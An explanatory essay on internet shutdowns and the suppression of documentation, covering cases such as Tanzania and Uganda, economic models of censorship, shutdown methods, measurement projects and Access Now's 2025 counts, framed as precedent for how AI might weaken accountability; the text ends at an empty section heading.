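# Internet Shutdowns and Suppressed Documentation as Precedents for AI Weakening Accountability

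## What accountability feedback is and where it can be cut

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access, or of a communications platform, for a population or place. Governments order shutdowns during wars, protests, elections and school examinations, and many shutdowns coincide with violence by the government's own forces. Tanzanian authorities cut off the whole country on election day, 29 October 2025, and kept it offline for five days while security forces shot protesters and bystanders. People filmed the shootings anyway. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the yearly survey of shutdowns from the digital-rights group Access Now, quotes the Tanzanian activist Maria Sarungi, who said the footage went out "in small batches" during the blackout and became essential evidence once the connection returned.

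Footage of this kind is the raw material of accountability feedback, meaning information about the conduct of powerful actors that reaches people able to correct or remove them, and the correction that follows. An officer who loses his post after a video of him circulates has received such feedback. So has the colleague who watches this happen and holds his fire the next time. Before either can occur, five things have to happen in order:

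1. Somebody witnesses the event.
2. Somebody records it, on a phone, in a hospital register or in a list of names.
3. The record leaves the place, over a network or in a pocket.
4. Somebody publishes it, on a platform, in a newspaper or in an archive.
5. People with power over those responsible act on it: voters, courts, superiors or foreign governments.

The routes that the information takes (a witness's phone, a mobile network, a platform, a court, an election) are accountability channels.

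### Where the chain breaks

A police officer who seizes a camera cuts the recording step. An internet shutdown cuts transmission but leaves the recording on the phone. A takedown, in which a platform removes a post or an account, cuts publication. Intimidation can cut any step, because a frightened person may stay indoors, keep the phone in a pocket, delete the file, not post it, or decline to testify.

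Tanzanian officials used several of these methods within about a week. Amnesty International's *Tanzania* (2025), based on 35 interviews and on 26 videos and six photos that the organisation verified, describes officers warning hospital staff not to speak out or record what they saw. Officers also took bodies from mortuaries to unknown places, so relatives searching for them could not see them. Africanews' *Tanzania partially restores internet access warns against image sharing* (2025) reports that after the connection came back, mobile phone users received a text message threatening treason charges for sharing images that could cause panic. A social media page of purported victims, which had drawn thousands of followers in a day, went offline the same evening.

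Documentation suppression means preventing, seizing, deleting or discrediting records of an event, or punishing the people who make them. Discrediting differs from the others because it leaves the record in public view but makes people doubt it. They may see a genuine video and do nothing because they think it was faked.

The chain is easier to cut at some points than others. A shooting on a busy street may have dozens of witnesses and nearly as many phones, so an officer who seizes one phone achieves little. But all that footage then has to pass through a few network operators and large platforms, which gives governments reason to go to those companies. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), notes that governments frequently rely on telecommunications firms to carry out shutdowns, through formal orders or pressure outside the law, and that firms have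 reported threats against their employees and infrastructure if they refuse.

Cuts also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Destroying a phone destroys the evidence on it, while a shutdown only delays the evidence from getting out, as Sarungi's account shows. A delay may still be enough to keep evidence from affecting a decision with a fixed date, such as when officials will certify an election result within days regardless of what emerges later.

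The last step can fail even when all the others work. The Tanzanian footage did get out, and a government inquiry recorded 518 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026), a republished Deutsche Welle report. Yet Human Rights Watch's *No Accountability One Year After Tanzania Election Violence* (2026) reports that a year after the vote, the authorities had made no arrests for the abuses. Some foreign bodies did react, including the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which spoke out against the crackdown. A safeguard that restores transmission does not ensure that anyone acts on the information.

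### Hiding a fact and stopping a crowd

A government may cut the network to keep outsiders from learning what its forces are doing, or to keep protesters from finding each other. In the first case, we would expect it to target images, journalists and links to the outside world, and to keep doing so after the streets have emptied. In the second, we would expect it to act before a planned gathering, target group messaging, and relax once the day has passed.

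Some cases fit one pattern fairly well. Angolan authorities shut down the internet for at least three hours on 19 July 2025, when protesters planned to march against fuel prices. This looks like an attempt to stop a crowd. In Equatorial Guinea, the authorities cut off internet access on the island of Annobón after a crackdown on protesters in July 2024 and had not restored it when Rosson and Anthonio published in March 2026. Fear of one gathering cannot explain a shutdown that long, but concealment or collective punishment could.

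*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) is the best-known attempt to separate two such motives. It compares two theories of why Chinese censors remove posts. Under the "state critique" theory, they remove posts that criticize the state, its policies or its leaders. Under the "collective action potential" theory, they remove posts that might bring people together to act, whatever the posts say about the government. The researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors reached them, and checked repeatedly to see which had been removed. Scathing criticism of leaders did not make a post more likely to be removed. Posts tied to protests and similar events were removed whether they supported or attacked the state.

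The finding covers one country in one period, and general criticism of officials is different from a video of a killing. The finding therefore doesn't show that censors with this motive leave evidence of atrocities alone. Researchers can still apply the method elsewhere by comparing what a censor removes with what the censor leaves and inferring the motive from the difference.

Total blackouts offer no such comparison because they cut everything at once, so researchers have to look for other evidence. If a government uses blackouts to hide killings, more deaths should go unreported on days without internet. The political scientist Anita Gohdes estimated unreported deaths in the Syrian civil war and found no systematic change on those days. She interpreted this as a sign that the regime used blackouts more to fight the opposition than to hide massacres, but she allowed that it may have been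 trying to conceal deaths and failing. Her test therefore measures the effects of blackouts better than the intentions of the people who order them.

A single act of suppression can be meant both to hide evidence and to prevent unrest. A picture of a dead protester is evidence for a court, and it may also bring the victim's neighbours into the street. Either motive could explain the Tanzanian warning about images that cause panic.

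### Blunt and selective suppression

Suppression can be blunt, like a national blackout that affects everyone, or selective, affecting only chosen people, posts or topics. Platform blocks and throttling fall between the two. A platform block makes one service unreachable while the rest of the internet works, and throttling slows a connection until photos, video or whole services become unusable. Togolese authorities used both after protests in June 2025. They blocked services including Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube, and from July to early September they slowed the internet every day from nine in the morning until midnight.

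Uganda shows how a blanket shutdown can become selective. On 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, the communications regulator ordered operators to suspend public internet access nationwide. The order, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Uganda Blanket Internet Shutdown Violates Rights* (2026), covered social media, web browsing and video streaming. OONI, a project that measures online blocking, describes in *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* an "exclusion list" that exempted health care, banking and government systems. After general access returned, social media stayed blocked. York (2026), in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, writes that governments treat connectivity as something to be "cut, slowed, or selectively restored". Selective restoration is perhaps the most telling of these, because it means the government is choosing which citizens get access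 back.

In 2022, OHCHR noted the same shift from blanket to more targeted interventions, and attributed it to the spread of communications platforms and of tools that can target them individually. It also warned that states with thorough control of their information infrastructure can censor systematically without ordering temporary shutdowns. A country with no recorded shutdowns may therefore be among the most heavily censored.

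### Who suppresses, and the reasons they give

Democracies also block communication channels. India imposed 65 shutdowns in 2025, its fewest since 2017 but still the second most of any country. That summer, Panama's government cut internet and mobile phone access in Bocas del Toro province for nearly two weeks during protests against pension changes. Rosson and Anthonio also list Albania's one-year ban on TikTok and the 14 hours in January 2025 when TikTok was unavailable in the United States, under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds. Their count includes interference with a channel whatever the motive, so the American TikTok case belongs in it but is poor evidence about governments hiding wrongdoing.

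Governments are not the only ones that cut accountability feedback. In Myanmar, the military regime imposed 76 of the 95 shutdowns in 2025, and eight other perpetrators, including resistance forces and neighbouring states, imposed the rest. Private websites did much of the removal that King and colleagues studied, because the Chinese government could fine or close them if they did not comply. *Digital Darkness*, an essay by Haghani, a law student, describes private organisations in the United States publishing the names, photographs and personal details of student protesters, many of them foreigners who risked their immigration status. The essay argues a case and does not count such incidents, but the mechanism is clearly intimidation, which requires no control of any network.

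Governments rarely give concealment as their reason. From civil-society records of 931 shutdowns between 2016 and 2021, OHCHR drew the following official justifications.

| Official justification, 2016–2021 | Shutdowns |
|---|---|
| Public safety | 189 |
| National security | 150 |
| Hate speech, disinformation or other content deemed illegal or harmful | 132 |
| Unknown | 228 |

The same records contain 38 shutdowns during school examinations, apparently to prevent cheating. Disinformation was a common reason for shutdowns before elections, and the Ugandan order of 2026 also cites "online misinformation" and "electoral fraud". OHCHR observes that violence spiked after many of the shutdowns justified by safety or security, and takes this as a sign that they often fail to achieve their stated purpose. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a government that expects violence will shut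 down the network beforehand, and the violence may then occur for reasons unrelated to the shutdown.

In 2025, authorities still publicly acknowledged only 33% of protest-related shutdowns. When they did, they cited national security and public safety, although most of these shutdowns accompanied protests against the government or by opposition parties.

Other stated reasons are more specific. The Taliban said they were acting to "curb immorality". Russian authorities justify widespread mobile outages as a defence against drones, though Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* points out that drones do not strictly need mobile internet and that many of the outages hit areas without drone attacks. Papua New Guinea's police minister blocked Facebook for two days in March 2025, citing misinformation and pornography, just as the prime minister had a court date in a corruption case. The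 timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the case motivated the block.

Not every stated reason for a shutdown is a pretext. Exam shutdowns closely follow the exam timetable. Iraqi authorities, for example, cut the whole country off the internet 36 times between May and September 2025, in step with exam periods. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) also notes that a government's justification influences what it censors and how. But a shutdown still breaks the feedback chain when its stated reason is sincere. When Sudan turned off mobile internet nationwide for exams in July 2025, during a civil war, nobody relying on a phone connection could send out a record of anything that happened during those hours.

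### Labour, cost and visibility

There are many precedents for suppression by human beings. They can show what certain kinds of actors did, how they did it, and what followed under the conditions of the time. To show that the same will follow under different conditions, we would also have to identify which conditions produced the result. It therefore matters which features of these cases depended on human labour, cost or visibility, because AI might change those.

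Labour is the clearest case. King and colleagues reported that a single Chinese website might employ up to 1,000 censors, and that China had an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors. People read the posts because software was easy to fool. For example, users would write "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonious", from the official slogan "harmonious society". This got past keyword filters but not human readers. Those figures are more than a decade old, and language models have since largely removed this weakness in the software.

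Cost restrains blunt suppression in particular, because a blackout also stops the ruler's own banks and businesses. The World Bank estimated that Myanmar's shutdowns caused nearly $2.8 billion in damage between February and December 2021. Uganda's exclusion list looks like an attempt to keep the blackout while avoiding some of the economic damage.

An internet shutdown is easier to detect from outside than the removal of a single post. When Uganda went offline, anyone abroad could see the drop in traffic data from Google and the network company Cloudflare. Removing one post causes no such drop. King and colleagues could study removals because they had copied the posts beforehand, and because Chinese sites in 2011 often put up a notice where the post had been.

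## Theories of why rulers suppress information they need

Suppression costs a ruler money and attracts attention abroad. It can also leave him ignorant, because he learns about brutal policemen and empty granaries from the same newspapers and online posts that citizens read. If he suppresses these sources, he may be among the last to learn that his officials are failing or that the public has turned against him. Rulers who need this information have a selfish reason to leave some accountability channels open.

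### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a 1998 book chapter, that the more subjects fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think, because frightened people do not speak ill of him. Wintrobe concluded that the greater a dictator's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu. In late 1989 he spoke to a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled in Bucharest, where tens of thousands had cheered him in 1968. This time people jeered, and video shows his shock. He and his wife were dead within four days.

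But Wintrobe's conclusion does not necessarily follow, because the police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt. Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to weigh the two effects. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both observe a public signal, such as the mood of a rally. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one sometimes gets them too, more often in a repressive state, where more people pretend. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which uses resources but guarantees his survival. The opposition decides whether to challenge him, and wins only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

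Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and popular rulers always get cheers at their rallies. If one in five unpopular rulers also gets cheers, hearing cheers raises the chance that he is popular to about 77%. If four in five do, the chance rises only to about 45%, so he learns very little from the rally.

How a ruler responds to a cheering crowd depends on how repressive his regime is. In a mild regime, the opposition believes the cheers and stays at home, so the ruler faces no dilemma. In a very repressive one, nobody believes them, and the ruler mobilises every time because his large security apparatus makes it easy. In between, a ruler who was probably unpopular to begin with gambles that the cheers are real, against an opposition betting that he is wrong. Ceauşescu lost such a gamble. Partly rigged elections can help a ruler because opponents find a vote he might have lost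 more convincing than a rally.

A ruler may also want to know what people think only so that he can punish them. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, the government censors less than it could because it needs to know when to invest in repression. A ruler facing this dilemma may therefore keep a channel open without becoming any more accountable.

### Watching the officials

Rulers also need to know what their own officials are doing. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, model a dictator who depends on bureaucrats to carry out policy but cannot watch them all. To reward good work and punish bad work, he needs to know how well they perform. Free media provide that information, but they also inform citizens, who may decide to remove him. The dictator weighs the benefit of better government against the greater risk of losing power.

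A dictator who lives on oil revenue loses less when bureaucrats do their jobs badly and has more to lose if citizens overthrow him, so he is more likely to censor the press and rely on secret police who report only to him. AI that monitored officials for the ruler alone could serve the same purpose. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin also tested this prediction with data on many countries over time. They found that media were less free where oil was plentiful, even after allowing for fixed differences between countries, and that the effect was strongest in nondemocratic regimes. This fits the theory, although oil may also pay for better censors or weaken the opposition in other ways.

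In that model the media are either free or not. Lorentzen (2009), in *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship*, lets the government choose how much bad news to allow. The players are a central government, a large number of local officials and the communities they run, and they move in this order:

1. The government sets the officials' wage, a punishment for any official whose community appears in a negative report, and a cap on the number of such reports.
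2. Officials decide whether to take the job, and those who get an opportunity for corruption decide whether to use it.
3. Each community does well or badly. This depends partly on its official's honesty and partly on nationwide conditions that nobody observes directly.
4. Journalists report on communities that did badly until they reach the cap, and the government punishes the officials concerned.
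5. Each discontented community decides whether to revolt.

As long as no revolt succeeds, the government keeps the profits of office, minus what it loses to corruption and spends on wages and punishments. An official gets his wage and whatever he steals, minus any punishment. A community that revolts gives up its current income for a chance at something better, and that chance grows with the number of communities that join.

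In this model, the censor wants to stop unhappy communities from learning how many others are unhappy. Suppose they would revolt if they knew that half the country shared their grievance. The government cannot cap reports of discontent at half, because once reports reached the cap everyone would know that at least half the country was discontented. It has to set the cap lower, perhaps at a fifth, so that readers know only that the true share is somewhere between a fifth and the whole. The press works freely in years when reports stay below the cap, but when the government cuts them off, it no longer learns the true level of discontent either.

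Up to the cap, more reporting makes corruption easier to control, because the government can deter it with lighter punishments when journalists expose bad officials more often. Lorentzen assumes that punishments burden the government disproportionately as they get harsher. Partial freedom therefore does best when corruption is harmful and the profits of office are large. It works only if journalists cover local failures and avoid national politics.

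Lorentzen's evidence comes from China. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that faulty blood donation, often with the collusion of local officials, had infected entire villages in Henan province with HIV. In 2007 a television journalist exposed that as many as a thousand people had been enslaved in brick kilns in Shanxi. The Central Propaganda Department often allowed reporting on a scandal for a while and then told editors to stop. These cases fit the model, but brave journalists exploiting gaps in the rules could produce the same pattern. King and colleagues found that Chinese censors tolerated criticism but removed posts tied to collective action, which is also what we would expect from a government that fears coordination more than criticism.

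*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014), the published version of the model, finds that a government may reduce media freedom when citizens get more information it cannot control, for instance from the internet. If citizens already learn some bad news from other sources, the government can tolerate less of it in newspapers. New technology for getting evidence out can therefore lead to tighter control of older channels.

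### A ruler's arithmetic

This example uses invented figures to show how these forces combine. A ruler would collect 100 a year if his officials stole nothing. Under full censorship, they steal 20. If he lets the press report local scandals up to a cap, they steal 10, but he runs a 1% risk of a successful revolt. With a free press, they steal 5 and the risk is 10%. A ruler who loses power gets nothing. The last two columns add oil income that reaches the ruler whatever his officials do.

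| Press policy | Expected income, no oil | With oil income of 200 | With oil income of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 85.5 | 265.5 | 985.5 |
| Partly free | 89.1 | 287.1 | 1,079.1 |
| Fully censored | 80.0 | 280.0 | 1,080.0 |

Without oil, even a free press is better for the ruler than full censorship. It recovers 15 from the officials, while a 10% chance of losing 95 costs him 9.5 on average. With 200 in oil money, the same 10% chance costs him 29.5, and a free press becomes his worst choice. At 1,000, full censorship becomes his best choice by a small margin, because a 1% chance of losing 1,090 costs him 10.9, slightly more than the 10 that limited reporting saves.

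The table assumes that a ruler who fully censors the press is completely safe, which Wintrobe denied. If the ruler's ignorance gave him even a 2% risk of overthrow, a partly free press would be best in all three columns. For a very rich ruler, the best choice depends on small risks that he has no good way to measure.

### Famine and newspapers

The economist Amartya Sen argued that publicity makes governments act to prevent famines, because a free press alerts them to hunger and makes it embarrassing to ignore. From 1880, British administrators in India had detailed famine codes that told local officials how to spot and respond to a coming crisis, yet major famines followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. Independent India, with elections and a fairly free press, has had none. China, which had neither, suffered a famine between 1958 and 1961 that caused between 16.5 and 29.5 million excess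 deaths.

China and India differed in far more than their newspapers, so comparing them provides only weak evidence on its own. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) instead compares 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992. It tests whether, after the same fall in food production, state governments distributed more public food where more people read newspapers. It also tests whether they spent more on disaster relief in those states after the same flood damage to crops. The regressions control for lasting differences between states and for events that affected the whole country in a given year.

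In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% drop in food production was associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile, the same drop was associated with a 2.28% rise. Relief spending also rose more with flood damage where circulation was higher.

Besley and Burgess tried several ways to rule out another explanation for their result, that people in educated, well-organised states might both read more newspapers and have better governments. The link with newspapers remained when they used only the part of food production explained by extreme rainfall. Papers in regional languages accounted for the effect, while those in English and Hindi made no significant difference. General education would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but it makes sense if local papers report local crises to the people affected. Besley and Burgess also used newspaper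 ownership to predict circulation, but this helps only if ownership affects relief in no other way, which is hard to be sure of.

The study measures food and money, so it does not show how many lives newspapers saved. Its findings may also not apply to autocracies, where people may learn about a government's failure but have no vote to punish it with, as Indian voters did. Higher voter turnout and closer political competition also made India's state governments more responsive.

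### Buying silence

Even elected governments can stop the news without censoring anyone. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a politician who pays the media to keep quiet, in cash or through favours to their owners' other businesses. Several outlets hold proof that the politician in office is bad, and he can offer each one a payment for its silence. An outlet that publishes gains audience revenue, which it shares with any others that publish. Voters then decide whether to re-elect him.

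If every other outlet has accepted payment to suppress a scandal, an outlet that refuses can report it exclusively and win the whole audience. The politician must therefore pay each outlet as if it were the only one in the country. If *a* is the revenue from an exclusive scandal, τ is what the politician must spend to give an outlet one unit of benefit, and *r* is the value of staying in office, silencing *n* outlets costs *n* × τ × *a*. He captures the media if that cost is no greater than *r*. For example, if *r* is 100, *a* is 5 and τ is 2, each outlet costs him 10. He can silence ten outlets, but eleven would cost 110, so he gives up and the story comes out.

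Having many independent outlets protects the public, even if they all print the same thing. Legal barriers to secret payments also help, because they make it more expensive to bribe the media. Peru in the 1990s shows how much a government may be willing to pay. Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, kept records of his bribes, and those to the media were about a hundred times larger than those to judges and politicians. The government collapsed soon after one television broadcast showed him bribing someone.

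The model also implies that a lack of scandals is hard to interpret, since Besley and Prat find that countries without them have either an extremely independent press or an extremely pliable one. For phone footage, *n* is the handful of network operators and platforms that carry it, regardless of how many people filmed. A government can also threaten those companies' licences, which may cost it less than a bribe.

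### Why total blackouts happen at all

Most of these theories favour partial and selective suppression, and *Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) goes furthest. In its model, the regime sets how hard it is for citizens to reach censored content, for example by making them get around a firewall. If access is easy, opponents read independent reports and comply with the regime when those reports are favourable, while supporters consume only state propaganda. The regime gains more compliance this way than it could through full censorship. By this logic, national blackouts are a mistake, yet governments keep ordering them.

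One reason rulers suppress information they need is that exposing corrupt officials benefits them over years, while a revolt may succeed within a week. If a ruler values staying in power at 100 and the harm a blackout does him at 2, he gains from it whenever it cuts his chance of overthrow by more than two percentage points. He may overestimate this reduction, especially if he is frightened. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a very repressive ruler mobilises without knowing whether he faces any threat. If we treat a blackout as a form of mobilisation, we should expect such rulers to order some unnecessary ones.

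Lorentzen found another reason a government might censor everything. When conditions are probably so bad that people would revolt even without any news, the government would benefit from honest reporting, because a low count of grievances would calm them. But nobody would believe a low count, since the government could have censored the rest. The only credible policy left is total censorship, which Lorentzen calls a media blackout, and people may still revolt.

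His model also treats the central government as a single actor, which real governments are not. Lorentzen notes that most Chinese investigative reports drew objections only from the local governments they exposed. Where local officials can shut down the internet themselves, the central government's need for information may not restrain them.

Killings by the state are the hardest case for these theories, in which the news concerns corrupt officials, bad harvests or public discontent, all of which a ruler would like to know about. A president who has ordered troops to fire on a crowd learns little from a video of the shooting, while his opponents, foreign governments and perhaps a future court may learn a great deal. He faces no dilemma, because he has no selfish reason to let such videos circulate. He would face one if the troops had fired without orders and their commanders were lying to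 him about it, because the suppressed footage might be the only account that does not come from the people responsible.

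## How internet shutdowns are carried out, detected and counted

A ruler who wants to keep such footage inside the country needs other people to do the work, usually engineers at a few phone companies and internet providers. The method they use affects which services keep working, who abroad notices, and whether the shutdown is counted in any statistics.

### Methods of disconnection

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use a standard called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other the ranges of addresses they can reach. If an operator withdraws its announcements, traffic from the rest of the world has no path to its customers, and everyone on the network is cut off, including banks and hospitals. An operator can also leave its routes in place and discard the traffic. Customers cannot tell which method was used, but an observer abroad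 can by checking whether the routes are still announced.

A narrower method is to turn off only mobile data. The phone company stops carrying data on its mobile network, in one district or everywhere, while fixed lines keep working. People in the street lose access, but offices stay online. Cloudflare noted that Syria's government cut only mobile connections during some school exams to limit the damage.

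Throttling slows a network so that text messages still go through but videos, which need far more capacity, do not. People can write about a shooting while their video of it stays on their phones, and they may blame a bad signal.

A provider can block a single platform in several ways. When somebody opens an app, the phone looks up the service's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the provider can return a false answer. It can also discard traffic to the platform's addresses, or install equipment that searches traffic for the platform's name. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, providers mostly blocked addresses, while some tampered with DNS, according to *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) by the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access. In Russia, each provider carries out the government's orders itself, so a site may open on one network but not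 another. Rosson and Anthonio counted 94 platform blocks in 40 countries in 2025, up from 77 in 37 countries in 2024. Facebook (31 blocks) and WhatsApp (27) were the most frequent targets.

A government can also do the reverse and block everything except a list of approved sites. Uganda did this for selected institutions with its exclusion list. China has gone much further, with domestic search engines and social media that comply with the state's censorship and surveillance rules. The Internet Society calls the result a "national intranet". Such a network avoids much of the disruption that makes blackouts unattractive, because local shops, banks and messaging services can keep working. A witness can still send a video to a neighbour, but only through a company that answers to the government.

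Satellite terminals bypass all these controls because they connect directly to a satellite, so governments have targeted the equipment and its owners. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. In Myanmar, six perpetrators closed cafés that offered the Starlink satellite service, arrested owners or confiscated terminals. Syria's communications ministry seized devices, which affected more than 5,000 people. In Chad, the authorities suddenly demanded permit fees, and two refugee camps with no other connection went offline for three days. In January 2026 Iran used a technically harder method, jamming the satellite signal with radio noise.

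In wartime, an attacker may not need an operator's cooperation to cut internet access. Seven perpetrators caused 18 shutdowns outside their own borders in 2025, through methods such as bombing cables and power stations or hacking providers. Thai authorities twice ordered internet, phone and electricity cuts for communities just inside Myanmar, hoping to stop online scam operations there. The scammers switched to Starlink and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a steep markup.

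### What outside observers can detect

Three public projects do much of the measuring. IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tracks BGP announcements, probes internet addresses to see whether they reply, and monitors the stray traffic that devices send to unused addresses. OONI's volunteers run tests on their phones and computers that try to open particular sites and apps and compare the results with those from an uncensored connection. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and its Radar service publishes how much of that traffic comes from each country.

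| Project | What it measures | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| IODA | Routes, replies to probes, background traffic | Platform blocks, throttling, small mobile cuts |
| OONI | Whether chosen sites and apps open for volunteers | Total blackouts, when tests cannot run, and places with few volunteers |
| Cloudflare Radar | Traffic to services that Cloudflare handles | Blocks on platforms it does not carry, and very local cuts |

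Combining signals helps detect shutdowns. In January 2026, for example, most of the addresses Iran announced under the newer IPv6 system disappeared several hours before Cloudflare saw the country's traffic collapse.

None of these instruments can show whether an outage was deliberate. *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a power failure at one facility in Honduras that hit at least 11 major providers and cut the country's web traffic by 63% for about three hours. On a graph, this could look like a government-ordered shutdown, so analysts have to use context. Cloudflare concluded that short drops in traffic from several Sudanese networks on successive days were exam shutdowns, because the dates matched the last four days of postponed school exams and Sudan had shut down the internet during exams before.

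Sometimes the context is ambiguous too. On 23 October 2025, while Cameroonian officials were counting votes amid protests, much of the country lost internet access for 17 hours. Two operators blamed a fault where a submarine cable comes ashore. The Central African Republic, which gets its internet through Cameroon, also went offline. Rosson and Anthonio took the quick recovery as a sign of tampering and counted a shutdown in both countries, while the Internet Society describes the cause as disputed. A quick recovery is weak evidence of tampering, because engineers can also repair faulty equipment on land within hours.

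According to the Internet Society, measurement often cannot confirm neighbourhood-level shutdowns, shutdowns in thinly populated regions, or sophisticated throttling. Mobile networks are especially difficult to measure because their traffic is hard to tie to a place. In January 2025 Myanmar's junta cut internet and phone lines in the township of Tamu while it was bombing nearby towns. Two local monitoring groups documented the cut. Residents had learned to treat such cuts as a warning, and an aid worker told reporters that "a loss of communication signals an impending airstrike". Remote instruments detect a national blackout far more easily than a cut in one township, so the public record probably understates the use of more selective methods.

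Evidence of past shutdowns also becomes harder to access over time. Oracle's outage monitor has gone offline, and IODA's data from before 2022 are no longer publicly available. Partly for this reason, older shutdowns in the Internet Society's dataset are more often unconfirmed than recent ones.

### Access Now's count for 2025

The most widely quoted totals come from Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition, which has more than 366 member organisations. They combine technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts, which lets them include places that instruments miss. For 2025 they documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023.

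| Context in 2025 | Shutdowns | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protest or political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |
| Coinciding with grave human rights abuses | 70 | 21 |

The rows overlap because six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns, and the 70 in the last row can belong to any context.

Access Now revises its totals as new information arrives. It originally published 283 shutdowns for 2023 and 296 for 2024, then raised those figures to 289 and 304 as it learned of more. The apparent rise of nine between 2024 and 2025 therefore compares a corrected figure with a first estimate, and the true rise may be larger. Better monitoring would also increase the totals, so we cannot tell from them alone how much of the rise reflects more shutdowns.

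Shutdown totals depend heavily on what counts as one shutdown. Access Now counts each exam period once because it considers the shutdowns in that period the result of a single decision by the authorities. Its six exam-period instances for Iraq in 2025 therefore cover 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 limited to the Kurdistan region. The gap is larger for Russia. Access Now cites emerging evidence of hundreds to thousands of disruptions across nearly every Russian region, but its dataset had 17 domestic shutdowns for the country when it published. If each disruption were counted separately, Russia would probably rank above Myanmar, which led the list with 95.

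Governments' failure to acknowledge shutdowns also distorts the ranking. Authorities acknowledged only a third of protest-related shutdowns, excluding those in India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders. When a shutdown affects a single district, a published order may be the only firm proof of it. India's count of 65 shutdowns may therefore partly reflect better official records than its neighbours keep, even though Indian officials follow the law poorly.

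### What "coinciding with abuses" means

A case counts toward the figure of 70 if there is evidence that state forces committed violence such as murder, torture, rape or apparent war crimes within the area and period of a verified shutdown. The shutdown need not have hidden the violence, helped it or had anything to do with it. This figure needs the most careful reading because it is easy to mistake for a count of cover-ups.

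A shutdown can be only loosely connected to the violence around it. On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms that had not met new registration requirements. The ban, one of the cases Rosson and Anthonio describe, helped set off mass protests. Police shot at the crowds, and security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban on 8 September, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, by contrast, heavy fighting was already under way when the authorities shut down the internet on 23 January 2025, as the M23 rebel group advanced on the city of Goma. The main documented harm from that shutdown was to obstruct humanitarian aid.

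Long shutdowns are also more likely to coincide with other events. A platform block that lasts for years in a country at war will almost certainly overlap with an atrocity. To learn whether shutdowns make killing more likely or easier to hide, researchers have to compare violence with and without shutdowns, but a list of shutdowns leaves out the cases without them.

### Why the Internet Society's ranking is different

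The Internet Society starts from the #KeepItOn coalition's definition of a shutdown, but in early 2026 its public tracker showed only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025, less than a third of Access Now's total. *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* states that the tracker misses some events. In July 2026, after cleaning up its data, the Internet Society (2026) introduced three levels of verification (acknowledged, confirmed and unconfirmed), which allow it to include reports that no instrument can confirm.

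India has the most shutdowns in the Internet Society's revised dataset for 2019 to 2025, with more than twice as many as Iraq, which is second. In Access Now's list for 2025, Myanmar is first and Iraq is tied with Palestine for seventh. The rankings differ partly because they cover different years and partly because the two organizations count shutdowns differently. For 2025, the Internet Society recorded 59 exam-related shutdowns and Access Now recorded 11. Counting Iraq's 52 disruptions separately could account for most of that gap.

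Ranking countries by days under shutdown changes the order again. China comes first because of a single entry, the block on Google, Facebook, YouTube and other foreign services. That entry's 2,556 days cover the full span of the dataset, which begins on 1 January 2019, long after the block did. Most entries are far shorter, with 70.8% of shutdowns lasting a day or less and 95.4% ending within 30 days. National shutdowns are especially brief, and 83.1% of them lasted a day or less. Some regional shutdowns lasted much longer, including those in Ethiopia's Tigray region (about 819 days) and India's Jammu and Kashmir (more than 550). Platform blocks that are still active have a median age of over 900 days.

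A country can rank first by number of shutdowns because of hundreds of short local cuts, or first by duration because of one block that never ends. Neither ranking shows whether a cut came when a short delay mattered most, such as during a vote count.

The trend also looks different in the two datasets. In the Internet Society's data, protest-related shutdowns fell from 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024, while exam-related ones rose from 17 to 85. The fall does not necessarily mean that governments have lost interest in silencing protesters, because the Society also files 389 shutdowns under "government action", a residual category for orders whose motive it could not establish, and some of those surely accompanied unrest.

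Among countries with no earlier shutdown on record, 9.5% had their first in a year after a land neighbour had one, compared with about 1.0% of those without such a neighbour. Governments may copy each other, but they may also face the same wars and crises. The Internet Society acknowledges that the comparison does not control for these.

### Late 2026 and shutdowns without an end

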